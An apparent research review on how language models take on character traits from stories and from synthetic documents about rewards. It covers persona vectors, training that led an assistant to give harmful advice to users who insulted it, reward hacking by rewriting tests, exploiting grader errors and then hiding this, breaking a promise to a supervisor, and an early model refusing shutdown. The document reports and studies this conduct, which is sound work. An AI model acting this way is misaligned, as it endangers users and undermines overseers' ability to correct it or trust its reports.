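A story about a thief usually contains several points of view. When a man keeps a purse he has found and a judge sends him to jail, the text may include the thief's excuses, the owner's complaint, the judge's remarks and the narrator's opinion of all three. Pretraining doesn't mark any of them as the person to copy. The child in the nursery can see that the teacher would scold her too, because she is a pupil like the classmate who took the toy, but a model has no such place in the story about the purse.

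Models learn about characters from fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares two versions of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. One version learned from Wikipedia, and the other also learned from novels. The researchers looked at the passages in unfamiliar novels where the second version had gained most, and found that much of its advantage involved characters, in both dialogue and narration.

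Larger models can keep track of several people with conflicting aims. Marks and colleagues give an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which continued a story in which Linda needs a reference from David, a former colleague who secretly wants the same job. David's reference is lukewarm. To write this, a model has to take into account what David wants, what Linda doesn't know and what the author is likely to find interesting. The example doesn't show whether the model would be honest if a user asked it for a reference.

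### The persona selection model

According to the persona selection model, post-training selects the character a language model plays, the Assistant, from the real people, fictional characters and AI systems that the model learned to simulate in pretraining. Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author and the Assistant to one of the author's characters. They do not claim the idea is new. Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus proposed versions of it in 2022, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as role-playing in 2023. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues made a base model into a rough assistant by showing it 14 conversations with a helpful AI, which made another helpful answer the most likely continuation.

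The theory predicts what a model will learn from an example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. In its strictest form, the theory treats training as an update of probabilities:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(character) × P(answer | request, character)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns a 98% probability to the Assistant being an honest programmer and 2% to it being a malicious one. An honest programmer leaves a serious security hole in one answer in 1,000, and a malicious one in half of all answers. If the Assistant's answer in a training example contains such a hole, the probability that it is malicious rises to 0.02 × 0.5 ÷ (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001), or about 91%. Real training changes a model in much smaller steps, and Marks and colleagues think the strict version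 of this account is somewhat too strong. Still, the calculation shows why a narrow lesson might have broad effects.

Jan Betley and colleagues found such effects in 2025. They trained models to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests, and the models began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. In another experiment, models trained to use archaic names for birds said that the United States had 38 states, as if they were living in the 19th century. Training on insecure code has no such effect if the user in the training examples explicitly asks for it. Honest and malicious programmers would both supply the code on request, so it is weak evidence of which kind wrote it. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

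By the same reasoning, training an Assistant to write a story about a thief shouldn't make it a thief, because honest authors write such stories too.

AI assistants also sometimes talk as though they were human, as one would expect if the Assistant is built from human characters. One Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded this.

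### Characters inside the network

Researchers can also look for personas in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. To find a "persona vector" for a trait such as cruelty, they have the model produce both cruel and harmless text, and then subtract one average from the other:

vector = average activations for cruel text − average activations for harmless text

If they add a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model is writing, its output becomes more cruel.

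In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied when such vectors appear in training. A base model doesn't follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex, who means to cause harm, and had the model continue from situations such as Alex finding a neighbour's wallet. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining for OLMo-3, a model with seven billion weights. Adding vectors from base models to the finished assistant changed its answers in the same way. But the early vectors pointed in a rather different direction from the later ones, and the vector for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

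So a model learns very early to represent a cruel character, and the representation survives post-training. Miles Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that post-training can also activate such a representation. In versions of GPT-4o that narrow training had made broadly malicious, the internal feature that most strongly controlled the malice also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Representations of emotion also seem to form early and survive post-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can detect emotion in the activations of base models as accurately as in those of finished assistants.

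In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, to find out where the Assistant stands among these characters. Each model answered 240 questions in every role, under five sets of instructions. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and looked for the direction in which the roles differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters such as bards to professionals such as reviewers and consultants, and the Assistant was almost at the professional end. Its activations most resembled those for roles such as generalist and interpreter. The least similar roles varied by model and included the fool, the narcissist, the zealot and the pirate.

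Base models also have the Assistant axis. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards the Assistant end and had them complete the words "My job is to", the models wrote more often about being therapists or consultants. This suggests that post-training built the Assistant largely from helpful people the model had read about, and later added that it is an AI.

But post-training ties the model to this character only loosely. Long conversations about a user's emotional troubles, or about the model's own nature, moved it away from the Assistant's end of the axis, while conversations about coding did not. When prompts told the models to play someone likely to help with a harmful request, they gave harmful answers between 65% and 89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% for the same kinds of request without a role. The angel and the demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but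 only the demon was especially likely to give harmful answers, so distance alone doesn't show that a character is harmful.

### What the theory leaves open

Marks and colleagues don't know how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. They describe two extremes. In the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has its own aims and the Assistant is only a mask. In the "operating system" view, the network only runs the simulation, and all the aims belong to the characters. An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters. For example, a model might learn to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics by switching to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The system would then mislead users even though none of its characters lied.

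Some evidence counts against the strictest operating-system view. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message rather than reply to it. In the message, the user promises to flip a coin, then send a pleasant probability puzzle if it lands heads or a request for help with mass poisoning if it lands tails. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, whereas its base model usually gave the two about equal probability across many versions of this test. The Assistant's preferences apparently influenced what the model wrote for another character.

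On the other hand, post-training seems to bring a persona's values into use. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to give a persona good values from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of those values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gap between them appeared only after post-training.

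The theory may also fit some generations of models better than others. The blogger nostalgebraist, whose earlier writing Marks and colleagues credit, suggested in a post on LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) that newer assistants have less coherent personas than older ones. This is a personal impression, but it would make sense if heavier reinforcement learning taught models habits that don't belong to any character in their training text.

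### Helpers who turn on rude people

If the Assistant grew out of human characters, further stories about people might still change it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tests this with short stories that contain no AI. A model wrote a dialogue between two people, then added narration. In each training example, a user asks for a story and the Assistant provides it, so the Assistant writes about the characters but never speaks as one of them in conversation.

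In the first experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which somebody asks a knowledgeable helper for advice about everyday matters such as planning a trip. In 5,900 stories, both people are polite and the advice is good. In the other 100, the person asking suddenly insults the helper, who stays friendly but begins to give subtly harmful advice. Another model then played the user in five-turn conversations about 12 new problems, including an insulin dose and a circuit breaker that kept tripping. In one set of conversations the user was polite throughout, and in another the user insulted the Assistant once.

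The Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite users. A version trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users. In one of the paper's examples, the Assistant first gives careful advice about the circuit breaker, then recommends bypassing the safety device after the user insults it.

Some of this might be the assistant giving in to pressure, since it may withdraw cautious advice when an angry user seems to have rejected it. The researchers ran a second test with fixed messages, in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. The user then asked for a choice between a safe option and a dangerous one, such as banana or honey for an eight-month-old baby. After training on 100 stories of sabotage, GPT-4.1 almost never chose the dangerous option. After training on 2,000, it did so between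 8% and 64% of the time, depending on the question. Training on 2,000 stories clearly taught the model to sabotage people who insult it. The evidence that 100 stories can teach this is weaker, though a second model, Kimi-K2.6, chose the dangerous option more often after training on 100.

In the second experiment, the characters' words were the same in every version and only the narration changed. A helper gives good advice about spreadsheets and also comforts people in distress. When somebody mentions a spreadsheet, her fingers settle happily on the keyboard in one version and stop mid-keystroke in another. She never says which kind of work she prefers, and the researchers used two other models to remove any story in which her preference was stated outright in the narration.

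After training on 4,000 stories, Kimi-K2.6 had to choose between tasks of the two kinds. It chose the spreadsheet task 66% of the time if the helpers in the stories had seemed to enjoy spreadsheets, 16% if they had seemed to dislike them, and 43% if the stories were neutral. The preference extended to tasks that the stories never mentioned. Models trained on stories about people who liked spreadsheets chose logic puzzles over recommending comforting films and books 61% of the time, compared with 32% for models trained on stories about people who disliked spreadsheets.

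Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing how a story might convey an evaluation. The model had to infer a character's feelings from how she moved, and its own choices then changed. A thief's visible shame might influence a model in the same way, as a film character's self-criticism influenced children in Porro's experiment. But a preference between two harmless tasks is much easier to change than a norm, because post-training doesn't counteract the change.

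### The affinity effect

Most stories contain more than one kind of person, so the researchers next tested which kind a model learns from. They trained Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 stories. In half of them the helper is kind and useful, and in the other half dismissive and unhelpful. When someone tells the helper not to do something, the kind one starts talking about bees and the dismissive one about crows. These odd habits are unrelated to kindness or rudeness, so they show which character the Assistant has learned from. The researchers also trained models with the bees and crows swapped, in case one habit was easier to pick up.

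When a user told the Assistant not to do something, it showed the kind helper's habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive helper's about 10%. It also favoured the kind helper over a sarcastic helper and over one who secretly gave bad advice. The gap was smallest when the other character was a polite person seeking help. In that case, the Assistant showed the helper's habit about 30% of the time and the help-seeker's about 20%. *Story Imprinting* calls this the affinity effect, meaning that the Assistant learns more from characters who resemble it.

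The Assistant had also learned the rival character's habit, which became the more common one when the researchers instructed the same models to be dismissive or sarcastic. In another set of stories, the rival was a helper who was sarcastic, used numbered lists and ended every reply in French. The researchers added these features to the model's instructions one at a time. Each addition generally made the rival's habit more frequent and the ordinary helper's less frequent, whether the researchers started with the sarcasm or the French.

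The effect doesn't depend on post-training. The researchers trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, directly on the stories and then used sample dialogues to make it speak either as a helpful assistant or as Fred, an irritable man who would rather be watching television. The assistant took up the helpful characters' habits. Fred preferred the habits of the dismissive and sarcastic characters, although he still took more from a helper than from a person seeking help.

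These pairs of characters may have differed in ways that the researchers didn't intend. A model that writes dialogue for a dismissive person will probably also give him shorter sentences and a different tone. The researchers avoided this in another experiment by writing stories with a blank for a university's name. They filled it with names such as Yale and Stanford in some stories and Middle Tennessee State in others. The name appeared on things like mugs and sweatshirts and played no part in the plot.

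GPT-4.1 then showed the habit of the elite-university helpers 49.6% of the time and the habit of the other helpers 21.7% of the time. Its opinions changed too. In one set of stories, characters with elite connections argued for protecting future generations, while characters from other universities argued for helping people alive today. After training on these stories, the model favoured future generations in 54.8% of its answers, compared with 27.5% when the researchers had assigned the universities at random. A second test, in which the model chose between charities, gave a less clear result. Training on the stories with random universities already raised how often it chose the future-focused charity from 16% to 69%, and linking that position to elite universities raised this only to 72%.

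The model may represent the Assistant as similar to people from famous universities, perhaps because the Assistant is an expert on so many subjects. The researchers think this is more likely than the model simply trusting such people. *Story Imprinting* cites earlier work in which a source's credibility had little effect on whether models believed a claim, though that work didn't set two groups of speakers against each other. Trust also wouldn't explain why anyone should defer to a Yale graduate about when to mention otters, one of the habits in this experiment.

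### Does this fit the persona selection model?

The researchers think their results complicate the persona selection model. The Assistant in these training examples only writes stories that users ask for. An honest author and a malicious one would both do this, as with the requested insecure code, so the probabilities in the formula should hardly change. Pretraining is also unlikely to have supplied a character who talks about bees whenever someone forbids something, so there was probably no such persona to select.

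One proposed explanation is based on the network's internal state. When someone insults a character in a story, training teaches the network to follow its current state with sabotage. When a user later insults the Assistant, the network is in another state, and the more alike the two states are, the more likely sabotage becomes. How the character behaved before the insult affects the state, which is why the Assistant copies patient advisers more than dismissive ones. The Assistant still describes itself as an AI while it does so and doesn't turn into the character from the story.

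This explanation accounts for the results, but it is hard to refute because so far the researchers have mostly inferred how similar the states are from how much the habits transfer. The experiment with sarcasm, lists and French is the best evidence for it, because the researchers decided in advance which instructions would make the model more like the rival. Measuring the activations directly would be a stronger test.

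A defender of persona selection could also reply that the model may have learned from the stories that helpful people sabotage those who insult them, and applied this to the Assistant because the Assistant is a helpful person. Marks and colleagues already accept that a model can learn about its character from plain statements, as in the experiments with Pangolin. The stories would then be evidence about a type of person that includes the Assistant, and the two accounts would disagree mainly about whether "persona" is a good name for what happens.

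*Story Imprinting* acknowledges that its training differs greatly from how language models are normally trained. The stories are short, repetitive and almost without plot, and each uses the university's name five to eight times, which is unnaturally often. Simple habits still transferred when the researchers mixed some of their stories with ordinary chatbot conversations, but the habits transferred much more weakly when they mixed the base model's stories with text like that used in pretraining. A few thousand stories at the end of training may therefore influence a model more than the same stories would among trillions of words.

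The researchers also tried stories about AI characters and found no significantly greater transfer than from stories about people. These preliminary experiments suggest that a character's helpfulness does more to make it resemble the model than its being a machine. Child psychologists similarly expected children to learn more from picture books about humans than from ones about animals, and the evidence for that is also doubtful.

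### Speaking as oneself

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compares learning from another person's thoughts with learning from one's own words. It starts from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a few core beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or unlovable, shape how a person reacts to everything else. The researchers trained ten models on about 340 brief reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. The reactions in each training set all came from the same belief, one of three negative and three positive ones, but hardly ever named it.

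Wu and colleagues then gave the models a questionnaire in which each situation had six possible replies, one for each belief. They looked only at kinds of question that the training had not covered, such as why something had happened or what the person would do next. Before training, the models chose each belief 16.7% of the time on average. Afterwards, the models chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often. Models trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable also said "I don't know" to factual questions about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief, even when both could answer correctly.

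The researchers also trained three of the models on the same sentences presented as the thoughts of a man called Sam. In Llama-3.1-8B, this produced a shift of 16.5 points, compared with 22.0 when the sentences were the model's own replies. In the other two models, the shift was about four-fifths as large as with their own replies. Models trained on Sam's thoughts changed their judgements about Sam somewhat more than those about themselves, but they also changed their judgements about Jordan, who never appeared in training. They seem to have learned partly about Sam and partly about people in general, including themselves.

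The difference apparently arose because the model produced the sentences as its own replies in a conversation, although the formats differed in other ways too. The word "I" does not explain it, because a written record of the model's own thoughts, also in the first person, had less effect than the report about Sam.

The beliefs kept between 44% and 88% of their original strength when the researchers removed the role used in training or told the model to be a helpful assistant. However, they depended surprisingly little on the situation. When the researchers corrected for how likely each reply was without its situation, the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. The models may have learned a way of talking about themselves more than a way of interpreting events. Learning a norm takes more than that, because a norm applies only to some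 people and situations.

### An early search through the training text

All these experiments give new text to an existing model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, instead traced a model's answers back to its pretraining text. Their method estimates how much more likely an answer would become if a given passage were added to the training text. It compares the change the passage would make to the model's weights with the change that would make the answer more likely.

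One of the answers came from an early version of Anthropic's assistant. When a user asked it to consent to being shut down, it refused and said that it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages only shared phrases with the answer. One was a news report about an Israeli government that had no right to "continue existing". For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passage was a scene in which Hal, the computer in Arthur C. Clarke's space novels, is sorry that its human companions must leave. The next was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

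The man in the desert wants to stay alive, although he is not an AI and nobody is switching him off. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the larger model was imitating at a high level of abstraction, which agrees with the later finding that an Assistant can learn from human characters. Their evidence is weaker than an experiment would be. They searched only part of the pretraining text, calculated the influences for models that had not yet been post-trained, and didn't retrain a model without the passages to see whether its answer changed.

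They also found that a passage lost almost all its influence when its key phrases came in the opposite order. This would make it even harder for a model to use a story's ending to predict the act that came before it, though the method might miss slower kinds of learning.

### The punished villain

If the affinity effect holds for ordinary text, a story in which a sneering swindler goes to prison may teach an Assistant very little about its own conduct, because the swindler is so unlike it. The story may still make the model better at writing swindlers, and anyone who persuades the model to play one can use that skill.

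In the example of the hundred purses, resemblance to the Assistant could matter more than punishment. Thirty of the characters steal. Suppose five of those thieves are polite and helpful, as are 65 of the 70 characters who return the purse. An Assistant that learned only from the polite and helpful characters would steal 5 times in 70, or about 7% of the time, instead of 30%. This result doesn't depend on whether thieves are punished, so a corpus in which pleasant people behave well could produce an honest Assistant even if every thief escaped.

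A story is more worrying when a patient, well-informed accountant quietly cheats a client who has insulted her. She resembles the Assistant until she cheats, and a prison sentence in the last paragraph comes too late to change that. In Bandura's 1963 experiment, whether the adult was rewarded or punished affected whom the children wanted to be like, but no experiment has yet shown the same effect in a language model.

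Rewards and punishments might themselves affect which characters a model learns from. In ordinary text, people who go to prison differ in many ways from people who receive medals, so a model could come to represent a punished character as less like the Assistant. Researchers could test this by adapting the experiment with the universities. They could write stories about two equally helpful people, one who talks oddly often about bees and one who talks oddly often about crows, and change only the last sentence. In one version, everyone thanks the first person and reprimands the second, and in the other version they do the reverse. If the Assistant then talked more about whichever animal the thanked person talked about, the thanks or reprimands would have influenced it, since nothing else differed between the versions.

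## Does text about what is rewarded change a model's behaviour?

Researchers have trained models on documents about AI systems, which describe what graders reward or what a particular AI does to get high scores. This is an easier case than a story about a jailed thief, where the model has to infer whether the lesson applies to its own conduct. If such direct text didn't change a model's behaviour, stories about people probably wouldn't either.

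Most of these experiments involve reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests might rewrite the tests instead.

### Documents about Claude's habits

In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published preliminary results in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large sets of documents. One set describes Claude as a model that reward hacks whenever it can, and the other describes it as a model that never does. The documents discuss reward hacking but contain no examples of it, so a model could not learn to reward hack by copying one. Both sets use words about rewards and machine learning about equally often, so any difference between models trained on them is more likely to come from what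 the documents claim about Claude.

The researchers trained base models of several sizes on one set or the other and then gave them tasks that invited cheating. In one task, the model had to write a persuasive review of a phone from its specifications, and the answer counted as a reward hack if it exaggerated the phone's features or played down reported faults. The models reasoned in a scratchpad that was supposedly hidden from oversight. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained a reward hack and the percentage in which the model reasoned about getting a high reward.

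| Model and measure | No documents | Claude reward hacks | Claude never reward hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Largest model, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Documents about a Claude that cheats nearly doubled cheating in the largest model, though more than 90% of its answers were still free of it. The pattern did not hold in two of the other models. Documents about a cheating Claude did not increase reward hacking in the second-largest model, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Documents about an honest Claude did not reduce it in the smallest model, which often strayed from the task anyway.

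The documents about an honest Claude also made the largest model reason about reward more often, even though it cheated less. Some of these documents claimed that doing what the user intends is the best way to maximise reward, so the model may have learned to seek reward more and to treat honesty as the way to get it.

In a more serious experiment, the models saw the code that would grade their Python programs, including a flaw that let a program replace the test. The researchers first gave the Haiku models a little reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of their answers. The model that had read about a cheating Claude then tried to replace the test in 0.09% of answers and succeeded in 0.03%. The model that had read neither set tried in 0.02% of answers, and no other model succeeded.

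More realistic post-training reduced these attempts to zero, or to a rate indistinguishable from zero, and removed almost all the extra deception the documents had caused. Weaker effects sometimes remained, including slightly more ordinary reward hacking, though some of these differences could be due to chance. The remaining effects tended to be larger after reinforcement learning than after training on example conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers. They tested the two methods separately and expect that using both, as developers normally do, would remove more of the effect.

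Post-training may also hide what a model has learned without erasing it. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on helpful example conversations until the models rarely reasoned about reward, then rewarded honest and cheating solutions alike. All the models began to cheat more, but those earlier trained on text about Claude cheating reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

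The set about a cheating Claude contained 149.9 million tokens, roughly the length of a thousand long novels, and the other set contained 92.3 million. Each model trained on its set three times at the end of pretraining, whereas ordinary text about reward hacking is spread far more thinly. However, most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens, and some of it was visible after about 15 million.

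### Chocolate in every recipe

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks led an experiment with documents about reward models, which developers train to score answers as people would and then use as graders. The documents described 52 systematic errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, however unsuitable, and scoring medical answers lower if they tell the user to see a doctor.

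The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors. It also exploited the other five, although it had never been rewarded for doing so. The documents had evidently taught it what graders reward, and the later training had taught it to act on that knowledge.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with the same documents and a different model, Llama 3.3 70B. After training the model on the documents, they generated several answers to each of many ordinary requests and counted how many errors each answer exploited. They paired the answers that exploited the most errors with those that exploited the fewest, and trained the model to prefer the ones that exploited more. They set aside five errors and tried to remove every example where any of them was relevant.

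This training made the model exploit both the practised errors and the five it had only read about. Simply training it to imitate the high-scoring answers worked less well: compared with when it had only read the documents, it exploited the practised errors more often but the other five less often. The researchers think their filter may have let through some answers that could have exploited one of the five but didn't, and that the model learned from these not to exploit them.

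The documents alone therefore had some influence, but much less than documents followed by training on pairs of answers. The model also did not always use what it had learned. To get it to exploit more of the errors when generating the training examples, the researchers told it to maximise the reward model's score and wrote the start of its private reasoning as a plan to do so. The model could also explain the errors. When a user complained that an answer about photosynthesis ended with irrelevant film recommendations, it replied that reward models prefer such endings, though later training taught it to hide this.

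Sheshadri and colleagues also found a feature in the model that was active both when the model read about the errors and when it exploited them. This suggests that its behaviour drew on what it had read. But the feature also responds to a lot of technical and scientific writing, so it does not simply represent the pursuit of reward.

The researchers also tested whether the models would exploit an error they had just discovered. They showed the models several news articles, one of which revealed a new preference of reward models, such as one for bullet points, and then asked about an unrelated article. For comparison, other versions attributed the preference to someone else, such as a mathematician. During training, the original model became 11 percentage points more inclined to follow the reward model's preferences in particular. The Llama model showed only a small increase, which could be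 due to chance. It may have learned to exploit the errors on its list without learning to look for new ones.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A model that gives honest answers may do so because its developers want honesty or because it expects graders to reward honesty. If the developers and graders want the same thing, the model's behaviour can't show which reason applies. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two reasons by training models to believe that developers and graders want different things. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

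A companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example from an OpenAI model partway through training. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered "4".

The researchers used synthetic documents to test whether text about what is rewarded changes a model's behaviour. Putting the grader's preferences in the prompt would be unreliable, because a capable model may realise that it is being tested and do what it thinks the testers want. The documents describe what graders and other authorities prefer, but never how an AI responds. If they did, the model might just imitate that AI.

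The researchers first taught models what a single authority wanted, but this failed. One model, which they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read about a fictional European regulation that favoured a certain programming style. It adopted the style because it inferred that the leadership must support the regulation. A model that learns what its grader likes might similarly assume that users like it too, and adopt it to please them.

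To prevent this, they taught each model about two authorities that disagree. For example, Python programmers can put text in single or double quotation marks, and the program works equally well either way. One copy of a model read that the grader prefers double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. Another copy read the reverse. Each copy read about 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens, once. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

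grader gap = rate of double quotes if the grader prefers them − rate of double quotes if the leadership prefers them

A model that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always sides with the leadership has a gap of −100, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero. The researchers converted the rates to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), when averaging over many tasks, because a habit that already appears 95% of the time can rise by at most 5 percentage points.

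They applied this to four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 sets of tasks, the grader gap grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the opposing authority was the leadership, the users or the fictional European law. The gap changed much less when two of those three opposed each other instead of the grader. The growth in the grader gap was clear on short Python problems but doubtful on a set of longer programming exercises.

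The researchers then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. In the test, the model needs a certain tool to finish a task, but a supervisor makes it promise not to use that tool. They trained one copy of the model on documents, half describing a grader that rewards finishing tasks by any means and half describing leaders who insist on honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

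The documents about a finish-at-all-costs grader barely changed the late checkpoint, which had broken its promise almost as often before reading anything. Almost all the effect came from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty. After reading those, the model kept its promise much more often, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. This is the best evidence so far that text about rewards can have some of the same effects as rewards. But the model may have kept its promise only because it expected to score well for it, like the child who leaves a toy alone only while the teacher is in the room. Both copies had also read a great deal about honesty, which may have made them somewhat more honest. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents.

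Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The researchers measured how often the models used a compact way of building lists that the documents said the grader liked or disliked. The average grader gap was 33 points for the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 2 and 15 points respectively. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the two models had apparently learned something broader than that. The result may be weaker for Kimi partly because the documents concerned OpenAI's graders and leaders, and a different company makes Kimi.

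### Does the grader gap measure reward-seeking?

To check their measure, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, the users or the leadership, and tried to identify each model from its gaps. This worked on short Python problems. On three other sets of tasks, however, the model trained to please users sided slightly more with the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model, since the version they started from already favoured the grader and had not fully learned its new role. They may be right, but the measure could also be biased towards graders, perhaps because the documents about them are easier to believe. For example, it is more plausible that a grader checks quotation marks than that a chief executive cares about them. Comparing the gaps of two checkpoints is therefore safer than interpreting a single gap.

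The late checkpoint's larger gap might just mean that it remembered the documents' claims more often while working, since it mentioned them in its reasoning more often than the early checkpoint did. The researchers repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model recalled the preferences correctly. The gap still grew, but on ten of the 14 sets of tasks this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, and on several it left none.

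Another possibility is that a better programmer thinks more about tests and grading in general. A good test would set the grader against Python's official style guide, which is just as closely connected with programming, but the researchers have not run one. They point out that the gap also grew on tasks about topics such as falsified safety reports, though these tasks still involved writing code.

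All the results about growth come from one training run. The tasks were mostly short, and finetuning may have changed more than the models' beliefs. Højmark and colleagues add that they had to adjust their documents and training repeatedly to get reliable results, so a gap of zero in a new model might only mean that the method failed. More capable models may also notice that someone has implanted a belief.

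### Knowing what graders reward

The results of Hu and colleagues and of Marks and colleagues seem to conflict on how much documents alone can change a model's behaviour. Hu's documents about Claude's supposed habits changed what models did straight away, but Marks's documents listing graders' errors had their main effect only after further training.

A likely reason is that some documents described what Claude does, while others described what graders like. If a model has learned that Claude reward hacks, and that it is writing Claude's answers, it can predict that the next answer will contain a reward hack. Models learned to answer in German from descriptions of Pangolin in the same way. Learning that graders like chocolate in recipes is not enough for a model to predict that the Assistant will add chocolate. The model also needs to represent the Assistant as trying to please graders.

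The two experiments are hard to compare because they used different tests, and because Hu and colleagues described both habits and rewards. Besides describing a Claude that cheats, their documents claimed that Claude aims above all to maximise its reward, that its training is easy to exploit, and that reward hacking is the most efficient way to get a high reward. Any of these claims, or their combination, could have produced the results. A better comparison would train one copy of a model only on claims about Claude's conduct and another only on claims about what graders reward.

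The work on o3 shows that documents about rewards can by themselves change the behaviour of a model that already tends to follow its grader. When asked directly, every checkpoint could report the grader's preference almost perfectly, but the later checkpoints acted on it more. This is Bandura's distinction between acquisition and performance. Earlier reinforcement learning on other tasks seems to have made o3 more likely to act on what it had learned, as the stickers did for the children.

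Text about rewards can affect two models differently even if they understand it equally well. A model that tends to please its grader will become more honest if told that graders reward honesty, and less honest if told that they overlook lies. Either statement will have less effect on a model that is honest for other reasons.

A model can also approve of an act without behaving accordingly. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this with about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. Earlier researchers had found that models that learn to reward hack often become malicious in other ways, but not if the training prompt describes the hacking as acceptable. Jose and Stastny hoped that training a model on the documents beforehand would make the prompt unnecessary.

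The documents seemed to change the model's view of reward hacking. It spoke favourably of the practice, defended it in debates, and approved of cheating answers that it had written itself. But when the researchers trained it on programming problems with tests that no honest solution could pass, it quickly learned to cheat and also became malicious. In one scenario, for example, a model can gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines ten measures of such behaviour, models given the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while models without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. A prompt with the same message did prevent the problem.

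Jose and Stastny think that documents can create a new association but can't easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and malice. In support of this, they found that documents could teach a model to connect reward hacking with particular ethical opinions, which it expressed once it had learned to hack. If they are right, a story in which everybody admires a thief may teach a model to praise that thief without changing its older associations with theft. For the same reason, bad stories might not easily override a model's good norms.

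### Changing only the consequence

None of these experiments shows whether a model can learn from a sanction on somebody else. A limited search found no study that kept a character's act the same and varied only whether others rewarded or punished it. *Story Imprinting* varied which characters performed an act. The documents about honesty for o3 come closer, because they describe similar dilemmas and vary which choice the grader rewards. But the grader they describe is the model's own, so the model learns about rewards it could receive itself rather than rewards given to somebody else.

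The proposed test with bees and crows, in which only the last sentence changes, would fill this gap. It could also use more ordinary habits. For example, one financial adviser might begin by asking the client a question and another by summarising the options, and their firm would praise one and reprimand the other. Each adviser would come first in half the stories, so that order could not explain the result. In additional stories, the firm could only praise, only reprimand, or do neither. These would show whether reward and punishment have separate effects, and whether punishment has the clearer one, as it did in Bandura's 1965 study.

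The researchers should measure information, evaluation and tendency separately. They could ask each model what the firm does to advisers who summarise, then which adviser behaved better, and then have it advise a user without mentioning the stories. Finally, they could offer a high score for each way of beginning, as Bandura offered stickers, to check that the models had learned both. If a model can't describe what happened to the advisers, its failure to change would be weak evidence about vicarious learning.

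Researchers would also need to train several copies on each set, because finetuning results vary from run to run. The effect might be small, too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 4.7% and 9.1% in the reward hacking experiment, they would need about 500 independent answers from each group.

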